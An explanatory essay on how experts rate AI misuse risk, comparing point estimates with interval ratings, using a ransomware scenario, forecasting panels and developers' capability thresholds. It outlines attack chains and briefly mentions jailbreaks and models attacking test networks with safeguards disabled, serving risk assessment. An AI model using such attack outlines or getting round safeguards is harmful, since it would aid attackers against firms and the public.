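# Interval ratings of expert uncertainty about AI misuse and dangerous capabilities

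## What experts rate in AI misuse assessments, and what one number leaves out

An interval rating is an expert's judgement given as a range on a scale, whereas most surveys ask for a single figure. An expert who is asked how hard a certain attack would be, from 0 to 100, might answer 40 to 70. The centre of the range is the rating, and its width measures how unsure the expert is. Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019) used this format in *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, in which 38 security specialists in the British government rated steps of an attack on a typical government computer system. AI developers and regulators now need similar judgements about how much an AI system would help someone who wants to do harm, and how much harm would follow. They mostly collect these judgements in other formats, and it is not obvious that interval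 ratings would serve them better.

### Misuse, capability and uplift

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. It does not include accidents or cases where the system acts against its operators' wishes. A dangerous capability is something the system can do that would help such a person, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software).

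*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyber risk models built at the research organisation SaferAI. One describes a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand money to release them. The attackers are a group of about ten people backed by roughly $1 million, which places them in the middle of a five-level scale running from hobbyists to the most capable states. The group rents its ransomware from a larger gang and breaks in through a known flaw that the victim has not patched. It copies the victim's data before encrypting it, so that it can also threaten to publish the data. The victim has between 75 and 250 employees, and the group hopes for about $100,000. Experts judge how likely a given AI model is to let such a group complete the attack.

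The word "lets" hides a comparison, because groups like this one already succeed some of the time without AI. Murray and colleagues put their unaided chance at 60% for getting in, 50% for running their own code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the encryption itself. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the chances multiply:

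0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

That is about one attack in nine, before counting other hurdles such as getting the victim to pay. Suppose an AI model raised the chance of running code from 50% to 60% (an invented figure) and changed nothing else. The product would rise to about 0.13. This increase is an example of uplift, the added chance, scale or harm of an attack when the attacker has AI help. Uplift can also mean more groups trying, more attempts by each group, or more damage per success. An expert may therefore rate a single step, a whole scenario, a capability or a risk. "Item" is the general word for any of these.

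Developers base rules on such judgements. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two: High, for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for one that could open unprecedented routes to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One $100,000 ransom is far below that, so the ransomware group matters to such a threshold only if AI makes a very large number of these attacks possible, or much larger ones.

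In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber security for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can, with no human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) bases the conclusion on test results "in addition to expert assessments", but gives no figure for how sure the experts were.

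### Why a test score does not settle the question

AI models' scores on cyber benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, have climbed quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

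This is strong evidence that the capability exists, but it gives no figure for the ransomware group. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas a criminal using the public version would have to get round them. AISI has also said that its simulated networks lack the active defenders a well-protected real network would have, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. On the other hand, a firm of 150 people may be much easier to break into than a network designed to be hard. The group's real odds could therefore be lower or higher than the test result.

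The difficulty is general. In the vocabulary of risk analysis a capability is a hazard, a source of risk, while risk itself combines the probability of harm with its severity. Between the two stand the people who would use the capability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, to give the short title its full due, makes this its main complaint: 

many researchers present a finished benchmark task as direct evidence of risk. That 2025 paper points to practical obstacles that may keep attackers from using a capability often, and to the large differences in damage between one capability and another.

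Some steps have no suitable test. Murray and colleagues identify social engineering (tricking people) as a gap in the benchmarks they used, so they had to substitute scores on technical tasks. Scores from different benchmarks also don't combine into one overall measure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists differences in the kind of task, the software surrounding the model, and what counts as success. Benchmarks have limits outside security too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

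Researchers can test parts of an attack with uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count such studies among the most comprehensive evidence available, but also among the most expensive, and the results apply to one model and soon become outdated. Whole attacks mostly can't be tested this way. Researchers can't have criminal gangs attack real firms, half of them with AI and half without, or let novices release a pathogen to find out whether they could make it. Records of past incidents are of limited help because few of them show what AI contributed.

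So the missing numbers come from people who know the attacks and, ideally, the AI systems too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They see questioning experts as partly a substitute for tests that do not yet exist, and caution that relying on it heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. If that is right, how experts express their uncertainty matters a good deal.

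### Two experts who both answer 60

The ransomware question should be worded so that it has a definite answer. For example, an analyst could ask, "Out of 100 attacks by groups like this one on firms like this one, how many would the attackers complete if they had full use of the model?"

Expert A has investigated ransomware cases for years and has tested the model at length. Expert B knows ransomware equally well but has hardly used the model. Both answer 60. A single number like this, with no range, is called a point estimate. When the analyst asks what they mean by 60, Expert A says 55 to 65, and Expert B says 20 to 100.

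Those ranges are interval ratings, and two quantities summarise each of them:

midpoint = (lower end + upper end) / 2

width = upper end − lower end

Expert A's midpoint is (55 + 65) / 2 = 60 and Expert B's is (20 + 100) / 2 = 60, so their single-number ratings are identical, but their intervals have widths of 10 and 80.

If the analyst records both answers as 60, the two experts appear to agree perfectly. A developer who wanted to add safeguards whenever 80 or more of the 100 attacks might succeed would see no reason to act, although Expert B thinks that outcome is possible. In its statement about Astra, OpenAI likewise judged what it could not rule out, without saying what was most likely. The analyst also couldn't tell from the recorded answers where further work would help. A week of testing the model might halve Expert B's range but would probably leave Expert A's unchanged. Ratings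 of high, medium or low have the same problem, as Ellerby and colleagues argue, because two experts who tick "high" may differ in confidence as much as these two.

An interval rating also leaves out the expert's best guess, which is the value the expert thinks most likely and need not lie at the midpoint. Expert B's best guess is 60, the midpoint of B's range of 20 to 100. Expert C might give the same range but think 35 most likely, because C expects that the model will usually fail against a real network but that, if it works at all, it may work nearly every time. The two ranges have the same midpoint and width, so an analyst who has only those two quantities cannot tell B and C apart.

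### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Expert B's 80-point range shows within-expert uncertainty, which is how unsure one person is about one judgement. Between-expert disagreement is how far apart different people's ratings of the same item are. Ellerby and colleagues observe that analysts often model between-expert disagreement but leave out within-expert uncertainty.

An average rating doesn't show whether experts are unsure or disagree with each other. If two experts each give a range of 20 to 100, both midpoints are 60, and so is the average. Neither expert knows much, but they don't disagree. If one gives 25 to 35 and the other 85 to 95, the midpoints are 30 and 90, and the average is still 60, but both experts are confident and at least one is badly wrong. More testing would help the unsure pair, while the confident pair should probably start by comparing assumptions, since one may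 be picturing a firm that keeps offline copies of its data and the other a firm that does not.

A range can also express different kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about a fact the expert does not know. Expert B does not know how well the model's performance on test networks carries over to real firms' networks, and better evidence would narrow the range. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, which remains even when the expert knows the underlying rate exactly. For example, a particular attack may fail because an administrator happened to install a patch the night before.

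Experts can easily confuse uncertainty about the average chance of success with variation from one attempt to the next. Suppose an expert knew for certain that attackers complete 60% of these attacks. In a batch of ten independent attacks, the number of successes would still vary, falling between four and eight about nine times in ten. An expert thinking of batches might therefore answer "40 to 80" despite knowing the rate exactly. A second expert might give the same range because they think the rate itself could be anything from 40% to 80%. Murray and colleagues want the interval to reflect only uncertainty about the average chance of success, as the second expert's does. Whether an expert keeps to that distinction depends heavily on the wording of the question.

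### Five ways to record an answer

Researchers can choose from at least five formats. The table shows how each might record Expert B's view. Where a format needs more information than the range of 20 to 100, the added figures are invented.

| Format | What the expert supplies | Expert B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One number | A point estimate | 60 |
| Midpoint and width | A lower and an upper end | 20 to 100, giving midpoint 60 and width 80 |
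| Best guess with bounds | The likeliest value, the lowest and highest plausible values and, in some versions, a confidence that the truth lies between them | 60, with bounds of 20 and 100 and 90% confidence |
| Full distribution | A probability for every part of the scale | 10% below 20, 25% from 20 to 50, 40% from 50 to 80, 25% above 80 |
| Belief and plausibility | For a stated claim, how much of the evidence supports it and how much fails to contradict it | "More than half the attacks succeed": belief 0.4, plausibility 0.9 |

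Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence. In Expert B's case, the evidence for the claim has a weight of 0.4 and the evidence against it has a weight of 0.1. The remaining 0.5 favors neither side. The theory leaves this weight undivided, whereas an ordinary probability would have to split it between the claim and its denial.

Few people can answer such questions, and some formats take more of their time than others, so anyone who asks for more than one number has to show that the extra answers add information. That depends on whether a wide range reflects weak knowledge or just a cautious temperament. Supporters of the richer formats also disagree about whether to treat the midpoint as the expert's best guess or ask for the best guess separately. A width of 20 may not mean the same thing around 50 as it does around 90, where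 the scale leaves less room. An expert can also give an honest range that leaves out a possibility they didn't think of. Finally, combining a dozen ranges and comparing the result with a capability threshold may or may not lead to a different decision than using a dozen single numbers.

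## The case for asking for a single number

Most surveys on AI risk ask for single numbers for good reasons, the most obvious of which is time. Jackson and colleagues write that questioning experts is often costly and slow, and that specialists are scarce. Suppose a virologist can spare an hour, and that a single number takes two minutes while a carefully explained range takes five (these figures are invented). The virologist could then give 30 single numbers or 12 ranges. With 30, a researcher can ask about the same outbreak under many assumptions about what AI can do, which may well be more useful than knowing how sure the virologist is of each answer.

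For some questions a range also adds little. An expert who gives a 30% chance that a certain attack will happen by 2028 has already expressed uncertainty about whether it will happen. The expert may think the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, but the average is 30%. Anyone who must decide now based on expected harm should therefore act as if the expert were certain that the chance is 30%. The range matters when the decision can wait for better evidence.

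### Checking the answers later

Once an event has or hasn't happened, a researcher can score the probability that an expert gave it. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives results for ten expert forecasters hired by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Over 157 questions, their median score was 0.0225, the score for giving 85% to the outcome that occurs. Their mean score was much worse, at 0.157, so they must have missed badly on a minority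 of questions.

Scoring can also show which way experts tend to err. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* covers 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, from a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Domain experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. By contrast, no later event could show that an expert was wrong to rate an attack's difficulty at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. But this is a problem with vague scales more than with ranges, since researchers can score ranges too, using somewhat more complicated rules.

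Experts may also be poor judges of their own doubt. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a survey that rewarded people for accurate forecasts of what economic development programmes would achieve two to nine years later. Superforecasters beat academics at estimating the ranges the results would fall into. Knowing a subject evidently doesn't guarantee skill at judging one's own uncertainty, and panels on AI misuse consist largely of subject experts. If one virologist gives wide ranges out of caution and another gives narrow ones to sound decisive, the difference in width mostly reflects temperament. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues for richer formats but concedes that analysts have more practice at estimating probabilities and may be more accurate with them.

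### What forecasting panels ask

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in rounds called waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked the same three kinds of people about major risks from AI. They gave one probability when asked whether something would happen, and quantiles when asked when or how much. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling at or below. The table shows some of the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

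| Question | Form of answer | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | One probability | 62% |
| Will an AI-related catastrophe kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100? | One probability for each scenario | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| When will the US, UK or EU first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds? | Quantiles | 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
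| How much cybercrime loss will people report to the FBI in 2031, if AI progress is rapid? | Quantiles | $70 billion, with a 25% chance of $93 billion or more |

On the first question, the median superforecaster answered 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Brevity matters for the catastrophe question because the institute asked it for three dates under two scenarios. That already required six numbers, and ranges would have required twelve. The answers ran from 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress to 10% by 2100 with rapid progress.

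Even here, the institute wanted more than one number when it asked about an amount. The median of $70 billion alone would not have shown the one-in-four chance of losses at least a third higher. The ransomware question also asks about an amount, the number of attacks out of 100 that succeed, so the case for asking for a single probability of a yes-or-no event doesn't easily apply to it.

The written summary also doesn't report how far apart the experts' answers were. Supporters of single numbers often say that the spread of a group's answers shows its uncertainty, but readers who have only the summary can't see that spread.

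### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, made fuller use of short answers. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. All participants gave a baseline estimate and then considered thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) had reached some new capability.

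The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The comparisons are probably more useful than the levels. If an expert's answers are all too high by the same factor, the fivefold rise and the proportional reduction from these measures stay the same.

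The forecasts of timing did badly. Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The error was easy to see because the forecasts were definite, which is an advantage of definite forecasts. However, the institute's chart of expected dates uses each forecaster's median. A median of 2032 doesn't show whether the forecaster gave 2025 a 1% chance or a 20% chance, and the first would be a much worse mistake. The error bars on the study's chart of risks are 95% confidence intervals for the group's median. They show how precisely a panel of that size estimates the median and don't include each expert's own uncertainty.

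*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasts with the results of an experiment that measured uplift directly. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Both groups of novices had internet access, and one also had LLMs. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

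| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters had thus underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. An analyst with only ratings of "high" or "moderate" could hardly have found that the errors were in opposite directions. The argument doesn't rule out ranges, because Parry and colleagues also collected and scored quantile forecasts.

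### Experts' grades and developers' thresholds

AI developers consult much smaller panels and sometimes attach a rule to the answers. Anthropic did so in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. More than a dozen specialists explored whether the model could help someone cause a biological or chemical catastrophe. They graded its uplift on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide).

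Anthropic had decided in advance how it would interpret the grades. It would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that the model had reached CB-1, its level for known weapons. For CB-2, its level for novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2, only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic concluded, partly from this exercise, that the model had not yet reached CB-2.

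This rule directly uses the spread of single answers, since one part depends on the middle of the panel and the other on its most worried members. Its weakness is that an expert torn between 2 and 4 has to write down one grade. If five experts felt that way and each settled on 3, the panel would record no 4s, although all five thought a 4 was possible.

Even exact figures are hard to use without a stated rule. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but wanted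 to know what higher number would have triggered it.

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about a different threshold, for models that could automate AI research. This threshold doesn't concern misuse, but the survey method is similar and its faults are instructive. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff members judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of them initially chose something other than the lowest available answer, a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly.

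METR, an independent evaluation group, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. An answer of "below 50%" could mean anything from 0% to 50%, so it can't establish that something is very unlikely. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. Entering a percentage gives a point estimate, which would have separated a 2% from a 45% without anyone having to give a range. METR also doubted that staff's stated confidence about AI's effect on their work matches how often they are right. Such poor calibration would make both single numbers and ranges less reliable.

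The later survey on Mythos Preview had 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these figures would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not do so this time. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The geometric mean was about fourfold, and Anthropic described the distribution only as wide. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what "productivity uplift" meant. Giving a range around the fourfold figure would not have clarified the term.

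A number is still easier to interpret than a verdict in words. METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another may take it to mean 40%.

### Agreement and ignorance

The main objection to single numbers is that when experts agree, readers can't tell whether they are all sure or all guessing. Experts A and B, for example, both answered 60 to the ransomware question. The virology forecasts show that agreement can be misleading, since most of that panel predicted a date after 2030 and were wrong.

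A single category can also confuse the size of a risk with how well anyone knows it. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Someone who saw only "low" could not tell that greater uncertainty had raised the rating.

Defenders reply that ignorance usually makes experts disagree. Where evidence is thin, people rely on different analogies and arguments, so their numbers differ widely. Lohn cites a study in which sceptical forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and concerned ones at 25%, a 250-fold gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 0.12% and 20% for two such groups, a ratio of about 170. Either pair of figures shows,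 without ranges, that the experts were far from a settled answer. However, the institute brought its 22 participants together because they disagreed, so the gap shows that single numbers can reveal a dispute, but not how divided experts are in general.

The 77 forecasters in the laboratory study are a fairer example, because the researchers chose them for expertise or a forecasting record. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the experiment's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues found that the middle half of the answers had moved notably closer together. This fits the idea that the original spread came from missing information, but some forecasters may just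 have moved towards the group.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that within-expert uncertainty and between-expert disagreement each made up roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts across all the panel's questions. For a panel of that size, the spread of single numbers across experts therefore captures about half of the variation. If variation here means variance, an analyst who relied on that spread would understate the standard deviation by about 30%.

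The case for asking for a single number is weaker for the small panels that developers use. Suppose one in ten qualified experts would have given Mythos Preview a 4. A panel of 13 would contain no such expert about a quarter of the time, since 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25. Recruiting fifty more specialists in virology and weapons defence would help, but asking the 13 how sure they are would be far cheaper.

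## The case for a midpoint and a width

A developer can find out how sure its experts are without asking them a second question. Researchers at the University of Nottingham, including Zack Ellerby and Christian Wagner, developed a format in which people answer by drawing an ellipse around part of a continuous scale.

### From an ellipse to two numbers

Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues, in *DECSYS*, present free software for running such surveys in a web browser. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre part-funded the work, and one of its staff is a co-author. Suppose an expert has to rate how difficult it would be for the ransomware group to run its own code on the firm's machines with the model's help, from 0 (very easy) to 100 (practically impossible). The expert draws an ellipse from about 35 to about 75 with a stylus. Two markers then appear on the line to show where the software has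 placed the ends, and the expert either confirms the answer or draws it again. DECSYS stores the two ends, 35 and 75, and the analyst computes the rest:

midpoint = (35 + 75) / 2 = 55

width = 75 − 35 = 40

Nothing in the stored answer favours 55 over 40 or 70. Ellerby and colleagues count this as an advantage of the ellipse over an older format, the fuzzy graphic rating scale, which requires an assumption about how strongly the respondent favours each part of the range. However, an analyst who then uses 55 as the rating is again making an assumption, that the middle of the range is a fair summary of it.

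DECSYS can also run on a closed local network. Its designers mention data security, which would matter to a panel rating the steps of a biological attack.

### Categories, words and follow-up questions

The supporters' main objection to "high, medium, low" is that it requires more precision than experts may have. If the three categories split the scale equally, the expert who drew 35 to 75 has to tick "medium", and the answer omits the fifth of that range that lies in "high". Each category is also a range, but the survey's designer chose it, and it is the same for everyone who ticks it. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, cite a 1982 study in which Aldrich and colleagues let people mark several points on an opinion scale and concluded that single-point scales "force a false precision of response".

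A single mark doesn't show how sure an expert is, as with Experts A and B. A mark in the middle of the scale may even come from someone who has no idea. A separate "don't know" box helps only experts who have no idea. An expert who knows a little must either guess, which hides their doubt, or tick the box and leave out what they do know.

Experts could instead express their doubt in words, but one person may call "fairly small" what another calls "moderate". In their cyber-security study, Ellerby and colleagues discuss a method from construction engineering that translates such terms into fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. They object that the method treats all experts as equally unsure about what the words mean. Ellipses avoid this translation, but they still require a scale whose numbers mean the same thing to everyone.

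A survey could also follow each rating with "How confident are you?" That would double the number of answers, and the expert's confidence may shift before the second question. "Confidence" is also ambiguous, because a person can be confident that a die will land on a number from one to six without knowing which one.

### What respondents thought of it

Supporters say an ellipse takes little or no more effort than an ordinary rating. Ellerby and colleagues asked 40 people, mostly from their university, to answer 63 questions with ellipses on a tablet. The experiment tested whether widths respond to missing information and unclear wording. Participants generally took 30 to 40 minutes including the instructions, or roughly half a minute a question. They then rated statements about the format from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They found it easy to use (4.18 on average) and a good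 way to communicate their answers (4.35), and they liked it overall (4.53). They tended to disagree that it was unnecessarily complex (2.05).

In *Insights from interval-valued ratings of consumer products*, Ellerby, Miles and colleagues got similarly favourable feedback from 40 people who had rated eight snacks. They caution against reading too much into such scores without comparable scores for other formats. This seems right, since people may be polite about any new format a researcher gives them.

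Two experiments did include a comparison. *Do People Prefer to Give Interval-Valued or Point Estimates and Why?* (Ellerby and Wagner, 2021) compared ellipses with single marks on a line. Its 80 participants spent about five minutes estimating the weight of a jar of sweets and the number of sweets of four colours in it. The ellipse did better on all four questions, including ease of use, possibly because choosing a single point is awkward for someone torn between several.

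In *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Ellerby and Wagner tested whether letting people answer with a range makes their central answer less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 120, the midpoints of the ranges missed the truth by 22.8 points on average, and single estimates missed by 23.5. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 40 people in each group the experiment would probably have missed a small effect.

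The other comparison was less favourable. *A comparison of scale attributes between interval-valued and semantic differential scales* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2019) reports a paper questionnaire in which 122 British adults rated how intrusive they found 18 personal questions. Some drew ellipses and others picked one of ten points. Respondents liked the two formats equally overall, and those who drew ellipses rated their format better for speed.

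Drawing an ellipse is probably no harder than marking a point. But the evidence comes from easy questions, such as how much people like a chocolate bar, so it is weaker support for using ellipses on an AI misuse panel. A virologist who gives a range has to think about what would make a task unusually easy or unusually hard, and better software doesn't shorten that. The Nottingham researchers present the ellipse as a compromise between ordinary scales and fuller methods that take experts through several steps. In 2021 they still listed a direct comparison with those fuller methods as future work.

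### A real range or doubt about one value

Ellerby and colleagues point out that an interval's width can mean two different things. A conjunctive interval is a real range. The numbers on the faces of a die run from 1 to 6, and every number in that range is correct. A disjunctive interval expresses doubt about one value. The total of two dice could be anything from 2 to 12, but only one total will come up. Ellerby and colleagues acknowledge that the ellipse is not designed to separate the two kinds. *Interval Agreement Weighted Average*, by Zhao, Wagner and colleagues, gives examples of both from railway surveys. A passenger may be satisfied with some stations and dissatisfied with others, which is a real range. A passenger who didn't check the time may be unsure how many minutes late one train was.

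The expert who drew 35 to 75 for the ransomware group could have meant either:

- **A real range.** The expert is sure that running the code would rate 35 at a firm with no security staff and 75 at a firm that monitors its machines closely, and was thinking of both.
- **Doubt about one value.** The expert had a single firm in mind but doesn't know how well the model writes exploits for the software it uses. The right rating might be 35 or 75.

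Both answers have a midpoint of 55 and a width of 40, but they call for different responses. More testing of the model could narrow only the second range. A developer could already conclude from the first that firms without security staff need help soonest. An expert may also have meant a mix of the two.

The instructions can add to the ambiguity. In the 63-question experiment, participants learned that a wider ellipse should show greater uncertainty, range or vagueness, which allows both meanings. On the DECSYS website, the developers say the ellipse records where people are on the scale and "how confident" they are. Two experts who had read different descriptions could use the same width to mean different things.

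Better wording removes most of the problem. An analyst who wants to measure doubt about one value should describe one firm, or ask for a total or average over a defined group of firms. The earlier ransomware question asks for a total, the number of 100 attacks that would succeed. The 100 include both easy and hard firms, so a range of 35 to 75 should express doubt about the total. The instruction from the sweets experiment is a good model for the rest of the question. Ellerby and Wagner told participants to cover the part of the scale where they believed the correct value lay.

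If the analyst wants the actual range across firms, they can ask for it directly: "Mark the range from the easiest of these firms to the hardest." If the rating of the average firm also matters, the analyst should ask about it separately. An expert might put the average firm at 50 to 60 and the range across firms at 35 to 75, which together give much more information than a single ellipse could.

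A badly written question can also produce a wide interval. Experts who don't know whether "the model's help" includes help from a version without safeguards may draw wide ellipses for that reason alone. Ellerby and colleagues suggest looking for unusually wide answers in pilot surveys, since they can point to questions that need rewriting.

### How the cyber-security ratings were made

The ratings that Ellerby and colleagues analysed in 2019 are older than DECSYS and come from an exercise at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (Miller, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of the exercise. GCHQ selected the experts, who included system architects, penetration testers (people who break into systems to find their weaknesses) and vulnerability researchers. Miller and colleagues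 count 39 experts, and the 2019 analysis uses 38.

Senior GCHQ staff presented a typical government system with core services, back offices, remote sites and mobile access. Its most sensitive information was at level 3 on an official impact scale from 0 to 6, so a breach could, for example, disrupt a regional power supply or cost millions of pounds. The staff also described ten attacks. In one, the attacker emails a malicious attachment to someone inside the system. Opening it gives the attacker control of that person's computer, which the attacker then uses to reach a computer at a mobile site.

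The experts sat at separate desks and worked in silence so that they wouldn't influence one another. They first ranked the ten attacks by how difficult each would be to complete unnoticed. A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, so they then rated the components that an attacker would face. GCHQ's technical team had sorted these into components that the attacker must break and defences that the attacker need only evade, such as a program that checks the content of incoming messages. The experts rated the overall difficulty of each, along with seven attributes for each component to be broken and three for each defence to be evaded. Each rating was an interval on a scale from 0 to 100.

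Ellerby and colleagues analyse 532 ratings of the overall difficulty of breaking components (14 per expert) and 418 of the overall difficulty of evading defences (11 per expert). Each expert therefore gave 14 × 8 + 11 × 4 = 156 intervals. Asking a separate question about confidence after every rating would have doubled the number of answers to 312.

Two features of the exercise make the widths harder to interpret. First, the organisers told the experts to assume that the system's software, and the way staff applied security policy, were typical of what the experts saw at work. An expert who had seen both strict and careless offices may have drawn a wide interval to cover them, while another may have pictured one office and drawn an interval that reflected only their uncertainty about it. Second, the organisers did not define 0 or 100. Two experts could have held the same view of a firewall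 but rated it differently because one took 100 to mean "beyond any criminal gang" and the other took it to mean "beyond any government".

### Which attributes suit AI misuse

GCHQ's technical experts wrote the questions for attacks on computer systems, before anyone had to ask what a language model would add to an attack. Some of the questions carry over fairly well to AI misuse.

| Attribute | What the CESG experts rated | Use for AI misuse |
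|---|---|---|
| Availability of tools (or, for evasion, of information) | How likely it is that something publicly available would help | Keep, but say whether the AI model counts |
| Inherent difficulty | How demanding the attack is from scratch, with no tools | Keep as the rating without AI |
| Going unnoticed | How easily the attacker escapes notice | Keep, and include detection by the AI company |
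| Frequency | How often public reports describe this type of attack | Replace, since few reports show what AI contributed |
| Complexity | How large or intricate the component is or, for evasion, how complex the defence is to provide | Replace for attacks outside computing |
| Interaction | How much the component handles incoming data | Replace for attacks outside computing |
| Maturity | How mature the technology is | Replace with how thoroughly anyone has tested the model on this step |

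The question about tools needs the most care. If experts count a widely available model as a tool, nearly every step may score close to 100, and the attribute won't distinguish between steps. A more useful question would be how much of the step the model could carry out for the attacker.

The question about inherent difficulty is probably the most valuable one to keep. For components that an attacker must break, inherent difficulty was also the strongest predictor of overall difficulty. An expert could answer the question twice, first as written and then assuming the attacker has the model. Suppose the answers were 60 to 80 without the model and 35 to 75 with it. The midpoint falls from 70 to 55, which is a rough measure of uplift. The width doubles from 20 to 40 because the expert knows less about the model than about the attack.

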